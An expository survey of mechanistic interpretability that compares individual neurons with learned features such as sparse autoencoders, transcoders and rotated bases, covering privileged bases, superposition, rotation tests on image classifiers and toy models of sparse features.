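# Individual neurons and learned features as units for taking small neural networks apart

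## Neurons, directions and the purpose of a baseline

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Anyone with the network's weights can record every number in the computation, but there is no agreed way to divide those numbers into parts. A researcher must decide what counts as a part before claiming, for example, that one part detects plural nouns and another uses the result to pick the verb.

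The obvious units for taking a neural network apart are its own neurons. The alternative is learned features, which are directions that combine many neurons. Researchers find them by rotating the axes of a layer or by training a second network on the layer's activity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe learned features as the dominant approach for language models and trace their popularity to a widespread belief, which they doubt, that neurons are uninterpretable. Settling the question requires comparing neurons with learned features, and such comparisons depend on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

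A simple layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, h = ReLU(Wx + b), is the layer's activation vector, and each of its entries is the activation of one neuron. The entries of Wx + b are the pre-activations.

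If the layer has n neurons, h is a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A basis is any set of n directions from which every point in the space can be built in exactly one way. The network comes with the neuron basis, but a researcher can rotate all the axes together and read off new coordinates. The rotation changes the numbers but preserves lengths and angles. Rotating the axes back recovers the original list, so the new list is an equally good record of what the layer did. Preferring the neurons therefore requires some other reason.

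### Why the axes matter where the nonlinearity acts

If a layer has two neurons with pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). A 45-degree anticlockwise rotation sends a point (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

- Rotate first: (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it at (1.41, 0).
- Rotate afterwards: ReLU gives (1, 0), and the rotation turns that into (0.71, 0.71).

ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. Adjusting the neighbouring weights can compensate for reordering the neurons or multiplying one by a positive constant. It generally cannot compensate for rotating the inputs to ReLU, so a rotation usually changes the function the network computes.

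Purely linear steps, by contrast, don't favour any particular set of axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model encodes its input words. If an arbitrary invertible matrix M is applied to all the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that read them, the embeddings' coordinates change but the model's outputs don't. Elhage and colleagues call such axes non-privileged. A privileged basis is one that the architecture treats differently from its rotations, which gives features a reason to align with it. They generally reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, and argue that asking whether a single coordinate is interpretable only makes sense there. They add that features may still fail to align with those axes.

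### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has both sorts of axes, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block expands its incoming vector with one matrix, applies an elementwise nonlinearity, and projects the result back down with a second matrix.

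Arora and colleagues call the vector just before that last matrix the MLP activations, and the vector just after it the MLP outputs. The activations come straight from an elementwise operation, so their basis is privileged, and their entries are neurons. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which also multiply two vectors entry by entry, and this too ties the computation to the coordinate axes. Each coordinate of the MLP outputs is instead a weighted sum over all the neurons in the block, and no nonlinearity follows to single it out. Some circuit studies used these outputs as their "neurons", which made neurons appear to perform considerably worse. The residual stream also has no privileged basis by design, since every block reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix.

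In practice the residual stream does not quite follow the design. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large one would spread over all the coordinates instead of being concentrated in one. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual coordinates had such outliers.

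The researchers needed a test for a privileged basis that did not depend on an arbitrary threshold, and chose kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. So if every feature has a random direction, the coordinates of one activation vector should look like a Gaussian sample, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied one fixed random rotation to them. A value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but the researchers acknowledge that a value of 3 does not rule one out, because it could also arise if the features' own activations were Gaussian.

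They then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, depends slightly on the axes, but a model with a rotation-invariant version had tails at least as heavy. Rounding error in computer arithmetic was another possible cause, but rotating the weights of a finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks learned as well as the ordinary one. In those models the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3. When all blocks shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in.

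That left Adam, the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates during training. Plain gradient descent moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights just rotates the path of training. Adam keeps separate statistics for each weight and uses them to rescale that weight's step, so the result depends on the axes in which the program stores the weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had identified it by elimination.

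Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero throughout with momentum, although the momentum model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They consider the question settled. One small architecture and one dataset are limited evidence about all transformers, but theory supports the same conclusion. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, reports that Adam separates two rotationally equivalent transformers from the first update.

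The exception shows only that some residual coordinates are unusually large, and large coordinates need not be interpretable. There is still at best a weak reason to choose the residual stream's given axes as units of explanation.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Even where the basis is privileged, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Polysemanticity is an observation about a single neuron, and it depends on which things the observer's concepts count as unrelated.

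Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents features as directions and has more of these directions than dimensions. The activation vector is the sum of the terms x_i W_i, where W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is its strength. Directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading along one feature's direction can pick up another feature. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along the second direction gives 0.1 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

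Interference between features that share dimensions is tolerable for two reasons. First, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Second, if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs, two of them are seldom active at once, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small interference from a single active feature. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five sparse features share two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon.

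If a layer with n neurons represents more than n features, some neurons must respond to more than one of them, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, in at least three ways.

A network may have fewer features than neurons and still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a small network might multiply two inputs x and y. A natural way to do this is to use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find neurons that fire when x is large and also when y is large, and will classify them as polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network doesn't have to fit in more features than it has neurons.

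A network may also encode information non-linearly, so that the size of an activation matters as well as its direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, show a residual-stream coordinate that carries different information at different ranges of activation. A non-linear code would produce this pattern, but overlapping linear features could also produce it.

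The most extreme case is a layer with no features in any useful sense. A network that memorises arbitrary items could give each one a binary code, with one neuron per digit, so that every neuron fires on a meaningless half of the items. Known constructions of this sort often need implausibly precise weights, so training probably does not produce them exactly, though it could conceivably produce a looser version.

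The right method depends on why the neurons are polysemantic. If the features are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, a rotation is enough to isolate them. Under superposition, a layer of n neurons represents more than n features, but a rotation supplies only n axes, so the researcher needs a larger dictionary of directions. If the code is non-linear or purely combinatorial, a list of directions is the wrong kind of description. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore not a reason to train a large dictionary.

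### The learned alternatives

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest method in use. It picks the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on until no dimensions remain. The result is a rotated basis, which loses no information if all the components are kept. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input through an intermediate layer, and Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed that one without a nonlinearity can do no better than PCA. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, refers to this result. However, PCA selects directions only by variance, and there is no particular reason for a concept to lie along a direction of high variance.

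Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, as in PCA. A standard procedure rescales the data to equal variance in every direction and then rotates it until the coordinates look as non-Gaussian as possible. As with the kurtosis test, the reasoning is that mixtures of many independent sources tend towards a Gaussian, so a direction with heavy tails is likely to be close to a single source. Standard ICA, like PCA, finds no more directions than there are dimensions, so neither method can handle superposition.

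The sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops that limit. It is a network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units of a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an activation vector x gives

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc,

where each row of M is one dictionary feature, c lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The number of rows is R times the dimension of x. With R = 2 and the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the dictionary has 1,024 features. Training minimises the loss

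L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second adds up the activations in c, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Each row of M has a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the features longer and the activations smaller. Cunningham and colleagues use the same matrix to encode and decode, which they found somewhat reduced performance on MLP data, and many later designs drop this constraint. The reconstruction is never perfect in practice, and *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity, cautions that the encoding is truly invertible only if the reconstruction loss is zero.

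A transcoder has the same sparse hidden layer as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input. The first term of the loss therefore becomes the distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. A transcoder approximates one step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes the network's state at one point. This makes the transcoder's features direct alternatives to the MLP neurons, which sit between the same input and output.

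All of these methods work without labels, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about what the network computes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates DAS with the hypothesis that a network doing addition stores a "carry the one" variable. DAS runs the network on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and on 30 + 47, where it is 0. It then reruns 17 + 25, but replaces the part of the activation vector that lies along some chosen directions with its value from 30 + 47. If those directions hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. DAS starts with random perpendicular directions and trains them on many such pairs so that the interventions have the predicted effects as often as possible.

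### Three kinds of reference point

A baseline is a score that a new method has to beat to count as an improvement. Suppose that 60% of the features in a dictionary pass some test of readability. If only 20% of the neurons pass the same test, the dictionary is a large improvement. If 55% of them pass, the improvement is very small, and getting it required a training run and introduced a reconstruction error.

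Neurons make a suitable baseline because they need no training, so there is no dictionary size or sparsity penalty to tune until the result looks good. They also represent the layer exactly, because they are the layer's own units, so neuron circuits need no node for reconstruction error. When Arora and colleagues assemble circuits from SAE features, they have to include that error as an extra node, and this unexplained activity may carry part of the behaviour. Everybody who downloads a given network gets the same neurons, whereas two people who train SAEs on it must each choose a width, a penalty and a dataset.

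Studies often omit this baseline. Arora and colleagues criticize a prominent 2025 study of circuit tracing with transcoders for not reporting the minimal control, which is to run the same tracing algorithm on neurons. They conclude that how much dictionaries improve on neurons is unknown, and ask researchers to compare every new dictionary method with MLP neurons.

A random basis instead tests whether any choice of directions would have done as well. A random rotation is as exact as the neuron basis and takes as little compute, but it lacks the link to the nonlinearity, which is the only difference between them. If neurons score no better than random directions, even a high score is not evidence that neurons are special.

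Researchers can confuse these two reference points. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it, and they test learned features mostly in the residual stream. Apart from its outliers, that stream has no privileged axes, so its "neurons" are closer to a random basis than to the neurons of an MLP. They are therefore easier for a dictionary to beat, and failing to beat them is a more serious problem than failing to beat MLP neurons.

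DAS, at the other end, is given the concept to look for and fits its directions to it, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a "skyline" for methods that have no such help. The gap between an unsupervised basis and DAS is only a rough estimate of how much room for improvement remains, because DAS is not a strict maximum. On one set of school science questions with the model Gemma 2, Mueller and colleagues also learned a mask that only selects among the existing coordinates. In its best layer the mask located the answer variable with 99% accuracy, against 94% for DAS, although DAS did better on average across layers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on the same benchmark, in which entrants achieved substantial improvements with non-linear methods, which a trained rotation cannot reproduce.

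## Rotating the axes of image classifiers

Researchers first compared neurons with random directions in networks that classify images. Most of these were convolutional networks, in which each neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. The filter's output is a map of where in the image it responds, so a layer with 256 filters assigns 256 numbers to each position. Two teams, one in 2013 and one in 2017, reached opposite conclusions about whether the axes of such layers are better units than random directions.

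### Top images judged by eye

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this method assumes single neurons are a good place to look. To test this, they ran the same search on random directions.

Let φ(x) be a layer's activation vector for image x, and let e_i be the axis of neuron i. The usual method finds the held-out images with the largest dot product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, which is the activation of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v, and so looked for images that maximise a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons' activations.

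Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs. In the MNIST network, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for neurons looked about as coherent as those for random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the information lies in the space as a whole.

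Their evidence was a few rows of pictures, without a score or independent raters. They described one neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. A description that may contain an "or" can be found for almost any row of digits. They also acknowledged that top images cover only a particular subset of inputs and don't explain how the layer behaves on the rest.

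### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The scoring has four steps:

1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
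2. Enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this active region with the labelled region of each concept, over the whole dataset.
4. Call the neuron a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap is large enough.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). For neuron k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

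where M_k(x) is the neuron's active region in image x, L_c(x) is the labelled region, and the sums run over images. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is generous, since two 100-pixel regions pass it if they share only 8 pixels. Changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. They scored each layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one of its neurons detects.

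Human raters also checked the automatic labels. People had found 194 of the 256 neurons in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, interpretable. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of most of the top image patches, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. The figures for the first layer were 37% and 82%, so the automatic labels are a better guide to late layers than to early ones.

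Bau and colleagues ran the rotation test on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. If most directions in conv5 correspond to some concept, rotating the axes should change which concepts appear but not how many. If training has aligned concepts with neurons, the number should fall. They drew a rotation Q at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space and scored the 256 new coordinates the same way they had scored the neurons.

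The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. With partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes unchanged and α = 1 applies the full rotation, the number of detectors decreased as α grew.

Rotation does not change how well the layer can discriminate between classes. If f(x) is the layer's activation and g is the rest of the network, a network that receives the rotated activation r = Qf(x) can compute g(Qᵀr), which equals the original output g(f(x)).

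Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested this in their longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained its upper layers from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. The two versions reached accuracies of 51.9% and 51.7%. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on the object photographs of ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both.

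### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of network probably does not explain the disagreement, because both teams studied AlexNet and the rotation lowered the score whether the network had learned scenes or objects. The choice of layer may have contributed. Szegedy and colleagues framed their question around the last feature layer, whereas Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that hidden neurons in a classifier's late, fully connected layers tend to respond to several concepts. Such neurons would have less of an advantage over rotated directions.

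The teams differed mainly in what they measured. Zhou and colleagues show a random direction in conv5 whose top images look like a consistent set of heads. Over the whole dataset, however, its IoU with the labelled heads is lower than that of the best single neuron. The top images show only the direction's strongest responses, while the IoU also falls when the direction responds strongly to something other than heads or misses heads.

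Random directions may look good by eye because a trained classifier tends to give similar images similar activation vectors. The few images furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another. If so, coherent top images are evidence about the layer as a whole, but only weak evidence about whether the direction is a good unit.

The Network Dissection score has its own biases. It excludes concepts that are missing from Broden. Because it counts distinct concepts, it would also fall if many rotated directions matched the same few concepts.

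A test that needs no labels avoids both problems. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a way to compare networks neuron by neuron and applies it to copies of ResNet20, a small image classifier, trained from different random starting weights. The copies matched better along their own axes than along arbitrary ones, and rotating the axes gradually worsened the match. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separate training runs to agree on them.

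### What a rotation test leaves open

These results are good evidence that the neuron axes are special, but they do not show that each axis represents a single concept, because random directions are a weak baseline. In a 256-dimensional space, a typical random direction gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, and so mixes all 256 neurons. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can still match one of them much better than such a mixture does.

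The scoring rule also keeps only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron with two meanings counts as one successful detector. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron may detect several concepts. Their examples from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, include one neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalisations of a concept, which is reasonable for horses and dogs but less obvious for ellipsoids and jets.

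De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, make the same argument about polysemantic units in general. They distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in independently trained systems from the claim that it lines up with an interpretable feature. The ResNet20 comparison tests the first claim, and Network Dissection tests the second.

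They gradually rotated the axes of 12 language models. When they matched the units of one small model, Pythia-160M, with those of the others, the average correlation was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The correlation dropped in every pair. These axes are coordinates of the models' hidden states rather than MLP neurons, and Adam creates only a weak preference for them, so a small drop is expected.

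De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to make the match as good as possible, and the original axes matched much less well than the rotated ones.

Rotating the axes of an image classifier can also make them more interpretable. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) learned a rotation of the last layer of several convolutional networks without using concept labels. The method trained perpendicular directions, each with its own threshold, so that only a small fraction of them would be active at any one position in an image. This was meant to reflect that many concepts exclude each other, as a patch of car is not also a patch of sky. On scores adapted from Network Dissection, the learned axes were more interpretable than the neurons, even though neurons can be much more interpretable than random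 axes.

### Human judgements of neurons and dictionary directions

Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye how coherent a set of top images looked. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated this judgement by having an image-comparison network rate the similarity of each direction's top five images. In an early layer of a ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet20, they compared the 256 neurons with 256 directions found by K-means, a clustering algorithm. The K-means directions had more similar top images. The comparison was fair in using equal numbers of units, but K-means looks for groups of similar activation vectors, which gives it an advantage on a score that rewards similar images. The difference in scores was largest for similarity of colour and shrank for higher-level properties.

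Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with human participants. They took 80 neurons, spread over many layers, from each of two ImageNet photograph classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. For each neuron, they used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn a dictionary of ten directions, intended to separate the patterns that the neuron might be mixing. This method approximates a table of activations A by a product ZDᵀ in which no entry of Z or D is negative. The columns of D are the directions, and Z records how strongly each is present in each image. They kept the direction that was active most often, because choosing the most important one would have favoured the dictionary.

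In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activated a unit, and nine contrasting images on the left. Between them were two new images, and the participant had to pick the one that shared the pattern on the right. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary directions.

In the first experiment, if all the images on the left showed monkeys and none on the right did, a participant could reject a new image of a monkey without recognising the pattern. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images for the second and third experiments from the same or related categories as the images on the right. They recruited 481 people for the three experiments, of whom 392 completed them successfully. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers with 95% confidence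 intervals.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 1.4 | 4.7 |
| II (categories matched) | ResNet50 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.4 | 8.9 |
| III (categories matched) | VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 4.4 |

Participants did better with the dictionary directions each time, by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is a moderate improvement on a strong baseline, since they answered about three quarters of the neuron trials correctly. The benefit was greater in deeper layers. In both networks, accuracy for dictionary directions rose significantly with depth, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

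A direction could be easy to recognise and have no effect on the network's output, so Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the output was to each neuron and each dictionary direction. The two had similar influence in ResNet50, and the dictionary directions had slightly more in VGG16.

Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged that matching the categories had only partly removed the shortcut. The task still tests only the upper end of a neuron's responses, because the nine images on the right came from its top 150, although it does so with a proper score. Colin and colleagues also learned a separate small dictionary for each neuron and tested one direction from it, which does not show that a single dictionary could replace the neurons of a whole layer. They leave dictionaries of full layers to future work.

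### How the basis changes the ranking of networks

The choice of basis also affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when judged by their neurons (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet50 scored higher when judged by dictionary directions (85.1% to 81.5%). An earlier automated comparison of neurons by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) put VGG16 ahead, 89.3% to 87.4%.

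Colin and colleagues explain the change by superposition. If ResNet50 packs more features into its layers, its neurons will be more mixed, and testing them one at a time will underrate the network. To measure this, they calculated how far each dictionary direction d is concentrated on a few neurons. In a layer with p neurons the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the ordinary length. A direction that lies along one neuron scores 1, and a direction spread evenly over all the neurons scores 0. With four neurons, a direction split equally between two of them scores 0.59. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but statistically significant difference, from which they conclude that ResNet50 has more superposition.

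The measurement supports only the weaker conclusion that ResNet50's dictionary directions are less aligned with its neurons. Superposition would produce this, but so would perpendicular features rotated away from the neurons. There is some reason to suspect rotation, because ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the standard VGG16 does not. Bau and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of concept detectors, and suggested that it helps a network rotate its axes during training. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing how many features a layer represents, and nobody has an independent count for an ordinary image classifier.

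## Toy networks whose true features are known

A researcher who trains a small network on synthetic data can decide how many features the data contain and then see exactly how the network stores them. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to learn when superposition occurs. Because researchers know the true features, they can also use these networks to tell when the neuron basis is the right description.

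### Compressing sparse features

Each input is a list x of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. With probability S, the sparsity, a feature is zero. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a hidden layer of only m numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The network uses the same matrix to encode and to decode, so its weights leave no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training minimises

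L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

summed over inputs and features, where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the five most important features and dropped the rest, and the bias b supplied the average value of each dropped feature. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the network began to store extra features as sparsity rose. It put the less important ones into antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions, while the most important features kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity all the features overlapped.

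To see why the ReLU matters, suppose that only one feature is active, with strength 1. Averaging over which feature it is, the loss is proportional to

Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, and each of its terms is zero when W_i·W_j + b_j is zero or less. Features in opposite directions therefore add no interference loss while only one feature is active. A linear network has no ReLU to remove negative interference, so overlap of either sign raises its loss, and storing more features than it has dimensions never reduces that loss.

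The smallest case, with two features and one hidden dimension, can be worked out by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features have importance 1.

- **Drop one feature.** With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature exactly and always outputs the average, p/2, for the second. The expected loss is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.
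- **Overlap them.** With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are exact unless both features are active, in which case each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is p²/3.

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Overlapping the features is better when they are active less often than that, and otherwise dropping one is better. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of overlapping them. If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, the crossover falls to p = 0.16.

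Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, because the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other where the loss curves cross. They found the same sharp boundary in trained networks when they varied sparsity and importance together.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two hidden dimensions, the best network points the features' directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart, so if the directions have length 1, their dot products are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81.

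Suppose that feature 1 is active with strength 1 and the others are absent. Reading the hidden vector along each of the five directions gives

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The two neighbours of feature 1 appear to be weakly present. A bias of −0.31 turns the list into (0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12, 0), and the ReLU leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the correct output is still positive, but it is too small. Longer directions can correct this. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, an active feature of strength 1 comes out as exactly 1, but weak activations still come out too low. Trained networks end up between these two cases, with slightly longer directions and a slight negative bias.

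The scheme can fail when two features are active together. If the directions have length 1 and features 1 and 3 both have strength 1, the readings are (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5). With a bias of −0.31, the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which is zero for both active features and positive for feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are tolerable because they are rare. At p = 0.05, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only about 2% contain more than one.

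The two hidden coordinates are hard to interpret. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the five feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, at approximately (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first coordinate responds to all five features, and the second responds to all but feature 1. Rotating the axes doesn't help. An axis ignores a feature only if the two are perpendicular, and no axis is perpendicular to more than one of these directions, so every possible coordinate responds to at least four features. A correct description needs five directions, but any rotated basis has only two.

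The hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense. For any rotation O, the matrix OW gives (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so the rotated network has the same outputs and the same loss. The coordinate axes are therefore arbitrary, as in the residual stream, and a dictionary that outperforms them has not been shown to outperform neurons.

The pentagon also depends on the data. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two perpendicular antipodal pairs. A rotation can then align each pair with its own axis, so that one feature has positive values and the other has negative values.

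Correlations between features also affect how a network arranges their directions. One network had ten hidden dimensions and two sets of ten features, with the features in each set always active together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so a rotated basis could isolate every feature on inputs from just one set, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. A rotation that works well on a narrow dataset may therefore fail on a broader one.

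### How much of a dimension a feature gets

The measure that Colin and colleagues applied to image classifiers could not separate superposition from a simple rotation. In a toy network the true directions are known, and a different measure can. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²,

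where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. Each member of an antipodal pair of equal length has 1/2. In the pentagon the value is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions D, and the pentagon reaches this limit, since 5 × 2/5 = 2.

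A feature's capacity doesn't change when all the feature directions rotate together. Perpendicular features each have a capacity of 1 even if they aren't aligned with individual neurons, while features that overlap have less.

Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity "dimensionality". In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, they found that the features' dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. They suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their toy model.

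Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing limited capacity among features. If extra capacity brings diminishing returns, several features can share a dimension, and the best allocation equalises the benefit of a little more capacity across them. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still bring more than that shared benefit, and no capacity if even the first small amount would bring less. If extra capacity brings increasing returns, it is never best for features to share a dimension.

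They worked this out exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares. The target is y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the network has D neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Once the output bias is set to its best value, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²,

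where k is the features' kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails that is 3 for a Gaussian. The first sum is the error in each feature's own contribution. The second is the cost of responding to combinations of features that have no effect on the target. A larger k makes the first error relatively more expensive, so the network gains by accepting more overlap.

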